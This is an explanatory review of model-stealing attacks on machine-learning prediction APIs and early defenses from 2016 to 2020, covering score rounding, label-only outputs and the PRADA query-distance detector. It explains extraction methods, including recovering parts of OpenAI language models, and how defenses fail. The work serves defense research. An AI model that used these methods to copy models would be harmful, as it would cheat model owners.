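# Early defenses for prediction APIs against model stealing, 2016 to 2020

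## What a prediction API reveals and how a defense is scored

A prediction API is an online service that returns a machine-learning model's output for any input a client sends, while keeping the model hidden. By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller firm, BigML, all ran such services. Customers uploaded data, had the provider train a model on it, and in some cases charged others to use the model. Google's minimum price was $0.50 per thousand queries. In this section, "owner" means the party that runs the API, and "client" means anyone who queries it, honest or not.

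A client who keeps the API's answers can train a second model on them until it behaves much like the first. The copy is called a clone, and building one from queries and answers alone is called model extraction, or model stealing. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek reverse-engineered simple spam filters through queries in 2005, but most of the literature dates from 2016 onward, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes extracting models that the researchers had placed on Amazon's and BigML's live services. Owners have money at stake because models can be expensive to develop. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a model whose hardware cost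 $61,000 per training run, and notes that the search for the best design and training settings often costs more than training the final model.

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers proposed four kinds of defense. A model's owner can return less information in each answer, monitor incoming queries for signs of extraction, alter the answers so that a clone trained on them performs poorly, or plant marks in the answers that later identify a clone.

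### Scores, labels and two kinds of client

Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input and returns a confidence score for each class. Each score is between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. Suppose an API sorts photographs from a garden camera into fox, dog and cat, and for one blurry picture it returns fox 0.70, dog 0.25, cat 0.05. The class with the highest score, fox, is the top label.

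An honest client mostly wants the top label, but the scores are somewhat useful too. For example, the client might automatically file every photograph with a top score above 0.60 and send the rest to a person.

A thief stores the same answer as a training example. Training adjusts the clone so as to lower the cross-entropy between the API's scores $y$ and the clone's own scores $\hat{y}$ for the same picture,

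$$-\sum_k y_k \log \hat{y}_k,$$

and this sum is smallest when the two sets of scores coincide. From one photograph the clone therefore learns that the animal is mainly fox-like, somewhat dog-like and hardly cat-like at all. A thief who has only the top label must train on (1, 0, 0) instead, which loses the part about the dog. That is a label-only attack, and how much the loss hurts the thief is a question on which several defenses stand or fall.

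Prediction APIs differ in how much they reveal. Jagielski and colleagues list five levels, from least to most: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the scores of the few most likely classes, all the scores, and the logits, which are the raw numbers from which a network computes its scores.

### How attackers build a clone

An attacker can recover some simple models by solving equations. Logistic regression, a standard two-class method, gives each of $d$ input features a weight and adds a constant, so it has $d+1$ unknown numbers, and each exact score gives one equation in them. Tramèr and colleagues recovered such models with 41 queries on average, for under ten cents on Google's platform. The attacker needs to know the type of model and the format of its inputs, but needs no real data, because random points serve as queries. The approach also worked on a small neural network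 with 2,225 parameters, where 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. It scaled poorly to larger networks. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tried the Tramèr group's method of retraining on artificial queries against a digit recognizer with 486,011 parameters, and after 102,400 queries the clone matched the original on about 6% of real digits.

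Jacobian-based augmentation needs a few realistic inputs. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced it against a digit recognizer hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service that returned top labels only. The attacker collects a small starting set $S_0$, has the API label it, and trains a first, poor clone. The attacker then asks of the clone, whose insides are open to view, in which direction each pixel would have to change to move the score of the assigned label most. (The table of all such sensitivities is the Jacobian matrix, hence the name.) A small step of size $\lambda$ in that direction turns each old input into a new query:

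$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho.$$

Here $J_F$ is the clone's Jacobian at $x$ and $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the API's top label. The set doubles each round, so 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad became 6,400 inputs after six rounds. When the researchers generated the additional queries with random noise instead of these steps, the clones failed to learn.

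The Knockoff attack uses a large number of images, which need not resemble the data the target classifier was built for. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) sent ordinary photographs from large public collections to specialized classifiers, including one for 200 species of bird, and trained a clone on the scores that came back. Only 1% of the bird classes appeared among the labels of ImageNet, the collection of 1.2 million images they drew on most. The attacker in this setting does not know the owner's training data, the design of the network or even what the classes mean. One variant picks the photographs at random, and another learns during the attack which kinds of picture draw confident and varied answers. The group also built what they called a reasonable copy of a commercial image API for $30. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) notes that the attack assumes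 access to a network that someone else has already trained on images, and an API that always returns the complete list of scores. The attack remains a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses it.

How closely an attacker's queries resemble the owner's training data matters a great deal. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) calls attackers "distribution-aware" if their queries share content with that data and "knowledge-limited" if they do not. A distribution-aware attacker is dangerous but may gain little from the API. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that such an attacker mostly uses the API as a cheap source of labels, and gains less from extra queries the better they already know the data. An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues is consistent with this. Their target was an image classifier trained on a billion private photographs.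 Their attacker had all of ImageNet, used the API to label about 130,000 of its images, and trained on the rest without labels. The resulting clone was 64.5% accurate, compared with 62.5% for a model trained with the public labels for the same 130,000 images. The API's labels therefore added two points, but most of the clone's accuracy came from the attacker's own images, which no defense at the API can stop the attacker from using.

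### What the attacker wants

An attacker who wants to stop paying fees needs a clone that does the task accurately, whether or not it makes the same mistakes as the original.

Other attackers want a faithful replica, mistakes included. They may wish to study the model at leisure, for instance to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Perfect replicas are hard to get by training. When Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained clones of a clothing classifier on identical data, the results agreed on only 93.4% of test images, because random starting weights and the order of the examples sent each run to a slightly different place. (They could recover the weights of a two-layer network directly, given very precise outputs.)

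A third use of a clone is to prepare attacks on the original model. The attacker looks for small changes to an input that make the clone's prediction wrong, then sends the altered input to the original in the hope that its prediction will be wrong too. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and the share of them that also cause errors in the original is their transferability.

Success at one aim is a surprisingly poor predictor of success at the others. Papernot and colleagues' clones of MetaMind's digit model were poor substitutes, with 81% and 67% accuracy against roughly 95% for the original. Yet 84% and 79% of the adversarial examples built on them fooled the original. *D-ADD* (2025) attributes the low accuracy to the attack's purpose, which is to trace the boundaries between classes. On traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues compared two ways of making new queries, using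 about 110,000 queries for each. Randomly shifting the colors gave 62.5% agreement with the original, and 27.5% of adversarial examples pushed the original into a class the attacker had chosen. Stepping along the clone's gradients toward random classes lowered agreement to 47.6% but raised the share of successful adversarial examples to 84.8%.

A defense can therefore hinder one attacker and not another. Juuti and colleagues found that withholding the scores lowered a clone's agreement with the original model by at most three percentage points. On traffic signs, though, it reduced the share of the clone's adversarial examples that made the original model predict the attacker's chosen class from 35% to 25%. Lowering a clone's accuracy to 67% may also not be enough, since the clone built from digits drawn on a trackpad was only that accurate and still produced adversarial examples that fooled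 the original model.

### The measures

Clone accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the clone's top label is the true class. Agreement is the share for which the clone and the original give the same top label, right or wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k \hat{f}_k(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)\right],$$

where $f$ is the original, $\hat{f}$ the clone and $D$ the test set. A clone can beat the original on accuracy and still agree with it badly, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. The choice of $D$ matters as well, because two models may match on real photographs and diverge on random pixels. Juuti and colleagues use a variant that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with other people's.

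The number of queries measures the attacker's effort. The query budget is the number an attacker can afford or is allowed. At Google's 2016 minimum price, 50,000 queries cost $25, so a defense that forced the attacker to send ten times as many would raise the bill to $250. That may stop a student but would hardly trouble a competitor, unless the extra traffic also exposed the attack.

On the owner's side the obvious cost is accuracy, and without that figure clone accuracy means little. Take three invented APIs:

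| | Owner's accuracy, undefended | Owner's accuracy, defended | Clone accuracy, undefended | Clone accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 91% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 92% | 52% | 80% | 50% |
| C | 54% | 54% | 50% | 50% |

All three owners could report that the clone is wrong half the time. Owner A's defense lowered the service's accuracy by one point and the clone's by thirty. Owner B's defense lowered the clone's accuracy by ruining the service itself. Owner C's defense had no effect; the clone is often wrong because the task is hard, and it is nearly as accurate as the original.

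*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) reports several attacks on undefended classifiers, each using 50,000 queries. On images of 256 kinds of everyday objects, the Knockoff clone reached 74.6% accuracy, against 80.0% for the owner's model. On the bird images, the owner's model reached 80.4%, the Knockoff clone 65.1%, and the clone from Jacobian-based augmentation only 6.8%. A defense tested on the birds against only Jacobian-based augmentation could therefore report single-digit clone accuracy even if it did nothing.

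Many defenses are label-preserving, meaning they alter the scores but never the top label, so they leave the owner's accuracy unchanged. How much they distort the scores is usually measured by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the scores. If the garden API turns (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) into (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), the distance is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.70, on a scale that runs to 2. The top label is still fox, but the honest client with the 0.60 threshold now sends the picture to a person, and the runner-up is now cat.

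All these numbers depend on what the attacker knows. Cryptographers have long followed a rule, stated by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, to assume that the enemy knows the full design of the system and lacks only the key. For a prediction API, this means assuming that the attacker has read the paper describing the defense and may have its code, but does not know the owner's secrets, such as the random key that decides which answers the API falsifies. An adaptive attacker uses this knowledge to change the attack. Because defenses are usually published, surviving only attacks by people who don't know about the defense is rather weak evidence that it works.

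### Main proposals, 2016 to 2020

The years are those of first appearance online; some conference versions came later.

- 2016: Tramèr and colleagues consider rounding the scores or withholding them.
- 2017: Kesarwani and colleagues propose a monitor that estimates how much of the model clients have learned.
- 2018: Juuti and colleagues present PRADA, which looks for unnatural patterns in the distances between a client's queries.
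- 2018: Lee and colleagues distort the scores while keeping the top label.
- 2019: Szyller and colleagues present DAWN, which answers a few queries wrongly so that a clone carries a watermark.
- 2019: Orekondy and colleagues choose altered scores that misdirect the clone's training.
- 2019: Zheng and colleagues add noise to answers near the boundary between classes.
- 2019: *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* proposes screening for inputs unlike those the model was meant to serve.
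- 2019: Kariyappa and Qureshi give misleading answers to such inputs and accurate ones to the rest.
- 2020: Jia and colleagues train the owner's model so that its watermark passes into clones.

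## Rounding or withholding confidence scores

The simplest defense is to send less information in each answer. An API can round its confidence scores to a few decimals, report scores for only the most likely classes, or return only the top label. The owner does not have to retrain the model or monitor clients, and clients still get the same top label.

How much this protects the model depends on what the attacker was getting out of the scores. For two-class logistic regression the answer follows from the formula that turns an input $x$, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ into a probability:

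$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+b.$$

The left side of the second equation is the logit of $p$. The attacker chose $x$ and received $p$, so each answer gives a linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant. Therefore $d+1$ answers are enough to solve for them, provided the equations are linearly independent.

A lender's model might have one feature, income, measured on some scale. For an income of 0, the API returns an approval probability of 0.2689, which has a logit of −1, so $b=-1$. For an income of 1, it returns 0.6225, which has a logit of 0.5, so $w=1.5$. After two queries, the attacker has the whole model, including the income of 0.667 at which refusals turn into approvals.

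If the API returned only labels, the same two queries would yield "refuse" and "approve", and the attacker would know only that the threshold lies between 0 and 1. The attacker could then query 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, halving the range each time, and after ten more queries would know the threshold to within 0.001. The attacker still could not find $w$ and $b$ separately, since a model with $w=3$ and $b=-2$ gives the same labels, but may only want a clone that makes the same decisions.

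### What rounding does to the equations

Rounding to two decimals changes $p$ by at most 0.005. A small change in $p$ changes the logit by about $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much. Near $p=0.5$ that factor is 4, so the logit is off by at most about 0.02. The factor grows quickly as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A score of 0.9742 has a logit of 3.631, but rounding it to 0.97 gives a logit of 3.476, so the equation is off by 0.155. Above 0.995 the API returns 1.00, and the attacker learns only that $w\cdot x+b$ is more than about 5.3.

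An attacker therefore does best to query inputs on which the model is unsure. The lender's two answers were in that range. Rounded, they become 0.27 and 0.62, which give $b\approx-0.995$, $w\approx1.484$ and a threshold of 0.670. The clone would treat an applicant differently only if the applicant's income fell between 0.667 and 0.670. Additional queries would shrink even this error, because different inputs have different rounding errors and a fit to many equations averages much of the error away. (Sending the same input again is no help, since the API rounds it the same way each time.)

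Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues support this. In 2016, BigML reported scores to five decimals and Amazon to 16 significant digits. They repeated their equation-solving attack on softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, with scores rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but the clones still matched the originals far better than clones built from labels alone. The attack chose its queries at random, so an attacker who chose inputs with uncertain predictions could probably have done better.

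A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds some figure, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and score. Because this leaves no equations to solve, Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf. Their attack changes one feature at a time, and when the score changes, it searches for the exact value at which the tree sends inputs to another leaf. It then explores the new leaf in the same way.

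Rounding can give two leaves of a decision tree the same confidence score, which makes them harder for an attacker to tell apart. Suppose two neighboring leaves both approve a loan, one with a score of 0.8731 and the other with 0.8694. An attacker who sees four decimals can find the border between them, but at two decimals both leaves return 0.87 and the border is hidden. The researchers tested rounding on public trees from BigML. On two of the six classification trees, the attack worked just as well until scores were rounded to two decimals. On the other four, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined it. Rounding the scores had no effect on the attack against the two regression trees, which predict a number such as a price, because the predicted number was different in every leaf. The owner could round the predictions too, but that would degrade what customers pay for.

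An API can also refuse incomplete queries. Some services in 2016 accepted inputs with features left blank, and BigML's trees returned the value at the node where the missing feature was needed. This let an attacker map a tree from the top down. For a tree trained on tax data, using blanks reduced the number of queries needed for a perfect copy from 101,057 to 29,609. For a tree trained on a survey about steak, the copy matched the original on 100% of test inputs when the attacker used blanks, and on 92% otherwise. Refusing incomplete queries affects honest clients only if they have missing data.

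### Labels only, on simple models

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how much harder model stealing becomes when the API returns no confidence scores. Their best general method, called adaptive retraining, spreads a limited number of queries over several rounds. The attacker gets the API's labels for some random inputs, trains a clone on them, and then queries inputs near the clone's own boundary between classes. Labels change only at a boundary, so queries near it are the most informative. For this reason, one later defense adds noise to answers there.

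The table gives the average number of queries per model, with the agreement reached in brackets.

| Target | With scores | Labels only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) | 20 times |
| Multiclass regression | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) | 100 times |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.2%) | 20 times |

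For the two-class models, the older method of Lowd and Meek searches along straight lines for points almost exactly on the boundary. It needed about 2,050 queries on average, and it was the most accurate method when that many queries were allowed. On the neural networks, random queries did about as well as searching for the boundary.

Even a hundredfold increase left the attacks cheap, because the starting point was very low. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the label-only attacks in the table would have cost about $0.41, $13 and $54. Whether an attack is worth the money depends on its purpose. For someone trying to get past a fraud detector, $54 is a trivial expense. Someone who just wants free predictions would save money only if they needed more than 108,200 of them, and Tramèr and colleagues doubt that attacking the neural networks this way would save money at all.

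Some models, such as support-vector machines, do not compute class probabilities, so their APIs already return only labels. Adaptive retraining still copied support-vector machines, including ones with curved boundaries, with over 99% agreement after an average of 2,050 queries.

### Labels only, on deep networks

The neural networks in those experiments had at most a few thousand parameters, and the label-only attack used up to 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, stealing an image classifier with 100 million parameters would take ten billion queries. But attackers train a clone on the classifier's answers and rarely try to recover its parameters. The clone often starts as a network that already recognizes ordinary photographs, and the attacker needs only enough examples to teach it the new task.

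Orekondy and colleagues tested how much the scores help such a thief. They ran the Knockoff attack with 50,000 queries, first with all the scores and then with only the top label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing the scores lowered the clone's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. On the 200 bird species, accuracy fell by 23.4 points, the largest drop in the study, which would bring the clone from 65.1% down to about 42%. They conclude that defenses that keep the top label are largely ineffective. That is fair for the simpler tasks, but a 23-point drop is larger than many purpose-built defenses achieve, so the owner of a bird classifier would have good reason to withhold the scores.

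The number of classes explains much of the difference. If 50,000 labels are spread evenly, the clone gets 5,000 examples per class with ten classes but only 250 with 200. The spread over 200 classes will also be uneven, because the attacker sends photographs of all sorts of things. Some species will rarely or never be the top prediction, so the clone will get few or no examples of them. With scores, the clone can learn about several similar species from one photograph of a sparrow.

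The effect of returning only a label also depends on the classifier's confidence. Replacing the full set of scores with a label changes them by an L1 distance of $2(1-p_{\text{top}})$, where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the top score. For the garden camera's fox, with a top score of 0.70, the distance is 0.60. Orekondy and colleagues report an average distance of about 1 for this defense, which corresponds to a top score of about 0.5. At that score, the label hides how the other half of the probability is divided among the remaining classes. If the classifier is 99% sure of nearly every answer, the label removes little information.

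An attacker can make up for missing scores with more queries. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, trained a second network to generate artificial images to use as queries. Label-only attacks do worst on rare classes, so they rewarded this generator for producing images that the clone sorted evenly into all the classes. The reward alone raised the clone's accuracy by about six points. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy, using labels only and about eight million queries, the clone reached 92.1% when the attacker started with photographs from 40 unrelated classes, and 84.5% when the attacker started with only computer-drawn triangles, circles and other shapes. With scores, it reached 94.0% and 91.2%, but that attack used 20 million queries, so not all of the gap is due to the scores.

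The same method worked on a classifier with 100 classes. The original was 78.5% accurate, and the label-only clone reached 72.8% after ten million queries, starting from CIFAR-10 photographs. That is about 100,000 labels per class, compared with 250 in the bird experiment, so having many classes makes labels-only theft more expensive but not impossible. Ten million queries would have cost $5,000 at Google's 2016 minimum price, and an owner who watches traffic has a good chance of noticing them. The starting material mattered at least as much as the budget, since a clone built from computer-drawn shapes reached only 43.6%.

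### Rounding and hiding scores from a patient attacker

*ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) tested milder versions of the defense against an attacker who has no real images. The attacker sends the API random noise, trains a clone on the answers, and then adjusts a new batch of noise until the clone assigns it a randomly chosen mixture of scores. The adjusted images become the next queries. People cannot recognize anything in them, but the clone improves with each round.

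One defense rounded the scores to two decimals, and another hid every score except the highest. When only the highest score is returned, the attacker fills in the others by dividing the remaining probability equally among them. If the garden camera returned only fox 0.70, the attacker would record fox 0.70, dog 0.15, cat 0.15. The camera's actual scores were 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so this guess is closer to them than (1, 0, 0) would be.

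| Classifier's task | Clone accuracy, all scores | Rounded to two decimals | Only the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 80.8% | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Rounding to two decimals gave no useful protection on any of the four tasks. On the digits, the clone improved by 4.7 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the added uncertainty can slightly improve training. Variation between runs seems at least as likely an explanation, in which case differences of a few points in this table mean little. The researchers also tested coarser rounding on the digits and the Japanese characters. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack somewhat. When they rounded every score to 0 or 1, the clones were still more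 than 80% accurate.

The one large effect is on CIFAR-10, where the ES attack's clone lost 11 points when all but the top score was hidden. The Knockoff clone lost 0.2 points on the same dataset when every score was withheld. The two experiments used different networks, so they are not directly comparable, but the choice of queries probably accounts for part of the difference. Knockoff queries are real photographs, and a good classifier tends to be confident about many of them. The ES attack deliberately makes images that receive mixed scores, and the lower scores for those images carry much of the information.

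The attack also needed around 120 million queries for each of the easier tasks and 750 million for CIFAR-10. Yuan and colleagues estimate the cost at $30,000 and $187,500 respectively at Amazon's prices, and argue that this is still cheaper than hiring experts and collecting data. That may be true for a valuable commercial model, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images to collect and label. Their results are good evidence that rounding does not stop an attacker with almost unlimited queries, but are less informative about an attacker limited to 50,000.

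### Why private training does not help

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a computation's result would be nearly the same if any one person's record were removed from the data. Owners can train models under this guarantee. Because it limits what a model reveals about its training data, one might hope it also limits model theft.

Tramèr and colleagues give a counterexample in which a perfectly private model is no harder to steal than any other. A training method for logistic regression ignores the data and sets every weight and the constant to zero. The method is perfectly private because no record influences the result. The model it produces returns 0.5 for every input. The attacker takes the logit, $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$, and gets the equation $w\cdot x+b=0$ for each of $d+1$ inputs. The only solution is that all the weights and the constant are zero, which is correct.

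Private training limits what a finished model reveals about individual training records. It does not limit what the model's answers reveal about the model itself, which is what the thief wants to copy. It does help against an attacker who plans to search the clone for traces of someone's data, because a clone built only from a privately trained model's answers inherits the protection.

A guarantee against theft would have to cover the model's parameters, so that no client could tell from the answers whether the API was running this model or one with slightly different weights. Tramèr and colleagues mention the idea but leave open how it would work and how much noise it would need. Orekondy and colleagues later tried ordinary private training as a defense against the Knockoff attack. It could lower the clone's accuracy only by also badly reducing the accuracy of the owner's model.

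### What honest clients lose

Withholding confidence scores does not affect clients who need only a label, such as whether a picture shows a fox, but many others use the scores to decide what to do next. Suppose a bank's model flags 300 payments a day as fraudulent and the bank has staff to check 100. Scores let the staff check the 100 most suspicious payments, but if the API returns only labels, they have to pick 100 at random.

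Acting on the top label alone can also be a mistake. If a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a serious disease, the top label is "healthy", yet most doctors would order a test. The label correctly gives the likelier outcome but omits the probability the doctor needs. An API could offer a second label for "needs a test", but the owner would then have to know in advance how bad each kind of error is for every client.

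Rounding to two decimals preserves both of these uses fairly well, but it harms clients who deal with rare events. An insurer that faces a $10,000 claim with probability 0.004 expects to lose $40, and with probability 0.0004 it expects to lose $4. Both probabilities round to 0.00. Rounding also ruins the attacker's equations at these extreme scores, but the attacker can switch to inputs that score near 0.5, while the insurer can't choose its customers to suit the API. The API's owner could keep such small probabilities distinct by rounding the logit instead, but the attacker would then regain precision at the extremes.

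Showing only the top few scores also makes the API less useful to legitimate users. A client who uses it to suggest five possible species to a birdwatcher needs five scores, or at least five names in order. Yuan and colleagues found that returning only the top score gave some protection on CIFAR-10, but they also describe this as a severe restriction for normal users.

### Recovering exact parameters

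Another line of research uses methods from code-breaking to recover a network's parameters almost exactly. It focuses on ReLU networks, a common design in which each unit outputs zero until its input becomes positive. As the network's input moves along a line, its output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off. The change in rate at that point reveals the unit's weights, up to scale and sign. An attack published in 2020 found these points by comparing outputs at inputs a tiny distance apart, which requires outputs with many digits.

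In the MIT student project *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found that rounding the raw outputs to steps of about half a billionth stopped the 2020 attack in all nine of their runs. At full precision, the attack had succeeded in eight of nine. Rounding changed an output by about one part in ten billion on average, which no customer would notice.

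They then changed the attack to take the largest step that stays on one flat piece, rather than the smallest possible step, and count how many rounding levels the output climbs. If the levels are $s$ apart and the attacker measures from a distance $R$ on one side of a point to $R$ on the other, the error in the slope is at most $s/(2R)$. Coarser rounding increases $s$, and the attacker can compensate by increasing $R$ until the flat pieces are too short to allow it.

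On two kinds of network with 10 or 20 hidden units, this worked in all six runs when the steps were about two millionths, but in only one of six when they were about 30 millionths, roughly the precision of four or five decimals. The students counted any copy with a relative error below 50% as a success, although finer rounding gave much better copies. Coarser rounding does not guarantee protection, however, since Noman and colleagues obtained useful copies from much coarser outputs in a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers.

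Researchers can now recover parameters from labels alone, at least for small networks. The first such attack, in 2024, took time that grew exponentially with the size of the network, and a 2025 attack avoided this exponential growth in principle. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) ran a complete label-only attack on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs, but each network took between 5 billion and 106 billion queries. At $0.50 per thousand queries, even the cheapest attack would cost more than $2.5 million, for a model with fewer than 14,000 parameters. The attacker must also know the network's architecture and be able to send any input. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) also reports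 label-only experiments on LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network.

Providers of language-model APIs face a similar choice, because some of these APIs return probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used those probabilities, along with a setting that let clients make chosen tokens more or less likely, to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

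## Detecting extraction from the distances between queries

An owner who does not want to change the API's answers can monitor the queries instead. Juuti and colleagues describe PRADA, which they posted in 2018 and published in 2019, as the first generic detector of model extraction. The name is short for "Protecting Against DNN (deep neural network) Model Stealing Attacks". PRADA examines each client's queries and raises an alarm if the distances between them look artificial. It needs neither the owner's training data nor examples of attacks, and it works even if the API returns only labels. Clients who do not set off an alarm get the same answers as before.

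### Natural and artificial distances

For images, PRADA uses the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixels. Distances between random pairs of points in a cube come close to a normal distribution, or bell curve. Images also occupy a bounded space, because every pixel has a minimum and a maximum value. Juuti and colleagues therefore expected the distances between an honest client's queries to look roughly normal.

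That premise is an extrapolation from a mathematical result about random pairs of points. PRADA measures the distance from each query to the nearest earlier one, and photographs are not random points. The support for the premise comes from experiments, in which histograms of the nearest distances for 200 ordinary digits and for 600 photographs of Belgian traffic signs were both close to a bell curve.

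The attacks this defense targets produce a different distribution of distances. Jacobian-based augmentation moves every pixel of an earlier query up or down by the same small step. A handwritten digit image has 784 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the step is 0.1, the new image is $\sqrt{784}\times 0.1 = 2.8$ away from the old one, whichever digit it shows, as long as every pixel can move the full step. Thousands of such queries produce distances concentrated at a few values, which appear as spikes in the histogram. Shifting all the red, green or blue values in an image by a fixed amount has the same effect.

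### The algorithm

PRADA keeps a separate record for each client. The record contains one list of distances, $D$, and a selection of the client's earlier queries for each class, called the growing set. Three things happen when a query arrives:

1. The API predicts the query's class.
2. PRADA measures the distance from the query to every member of that class's growing set, and adds the smallest distance to $D$.
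3. If this smallest distance is above the class's threshold $T$, the query joins the growing set and PRADA recalculates the threshold.

The threshold is the mean minus the standard deviation of the distances at which the members joined, but it never decreases. The first query in a class has no earlier query to compare with, so it joins with a distance of 0 and adds nothing to $D$.

Suppose each input is a single number, and a client sends 0, 10, 4 and 4.3, which the API puts in the same class.

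| Query | Nearest distance | Joins the set? | Members' distances afterwards | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | yes | 0, 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 0, 10, 4 | 0.56 |
| 4.3 | 0.3 | no | 0, 10, 4 | 0.56 |

After the third query, the members' distances have a mean of 4.67 and a standard deviation of 4.11 (dividing by three, the number of values), so the threshold is about 0.56. The fourth query is 0.3 from its nearest neighbor, which is below the threshold, so PRADA records the 0.3 in $D$ but does not add the query to the growing set. If the client sent 4.5 next, PRADA would compare it with 4, not 4.3, and record a distance of 0.5.

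Leaving out near-duplicates saves memory and comparisons. The evidence against an attacker is still there, because $D$ holds every small distance.

Once $D$ has more than 100 entries, PRADA starts testing whether they look normal. It first drops any distance more than three standard deviations from the mean, which for a true normal distribution would remove only about 0.3% of the values. It then computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic from the $n$ distances that remain:

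$$W = \frac{(a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \cdots + a_n d_n)^2}{(d_1 - \bar{d})^2 + (d_2 - \bar{d})^2 + \cdots + (d_n - \bar{d})^2}.$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the distances from smallest to largest, $\bar{d}$ is their mean, and the constants $a_1$ to $a_n$ come from where the values of a sorted normal sample would be expected to fall. $W$ is close to 1 if the sorted distances are spaced like a normal sample, and lower if they bunch up. For three values the constants are about −0.707, 0 and 0.707. The three distances in the table, 10, 4 and 0.3, are spread fairly evenly and give $W = 0.98$. Distances of 10, 0.3 and 0.3 would give 0.75, the lowest value possible with three. (Three distances are far too few for a real test, which is why PRADA waits.)

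PRADA raises an alarm if $W$ is below a detection threshold $\delta$, so a higher $\delta$ makes the detector stricter. It repeats the test after every query, and the alarm clears if $W$ rises back to $\delta$ or higher. Juuti and colleagues tried two other tests of normality and chose this one because it gave the largest gap between honest and attacking clients.

The owner has to choose $\delta$. The researchers suggest running a trial with only honest clients and then picking the highest $\delta$ that caused no false alarms. For inputs other than images, the owner also needs a sensible measure of distance, such as the difference in decibels for sound.

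### Tests on digits and traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a digit classifier with about 98% accuracy and a traffic-sign classifier with about 95%. They replayed the queries from four attacks in their original order and recorded when PRADA first raised an alarm. The first attack, by Tramèr's group, starts with random images and then searches along lines for the boundaries between classes. The second is Papernot's Jacobian-based augmentation. The researchers developed the other two themselves. One, T-RND, steps along the clone's gradients toward randomly chosen classes. The other shifts colors at random, and they used it only on the traffic signs.

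| Classifier and $\delta$ | False alarms | Line search | Jacobian-based augmentation | T-RND | Color shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | – |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out image sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

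The last four columns give the number of queries before detection. Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real or random images to crafted ones, which happened after 100 queries on the digits, 430 on the signs and about 5,000 in the line search. On the digits, an alarm at 120 queries is close to the earliest possible, because the first query in each of the ten classes adds nothing to $D$ and PRADA runs its first test only after collecting 101 distances.

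Even if the alarm goes off quickly, the attacker keeps the answers to the real images. On the digits, an attacker who tuned the training settings well could use the 100 real images alone to train a clone that agreed with the original on 82.9% of test images. With about 102,000 more queries, the same attack reached 97.9%. On the traffic signs, the 430 real images gave only 32.0% agreement, so stopping the attack at that point would have protected more of the model. Slow detection of the line search matters less, because that attack produced useless clones of both networks even with more than 100,000 queries.

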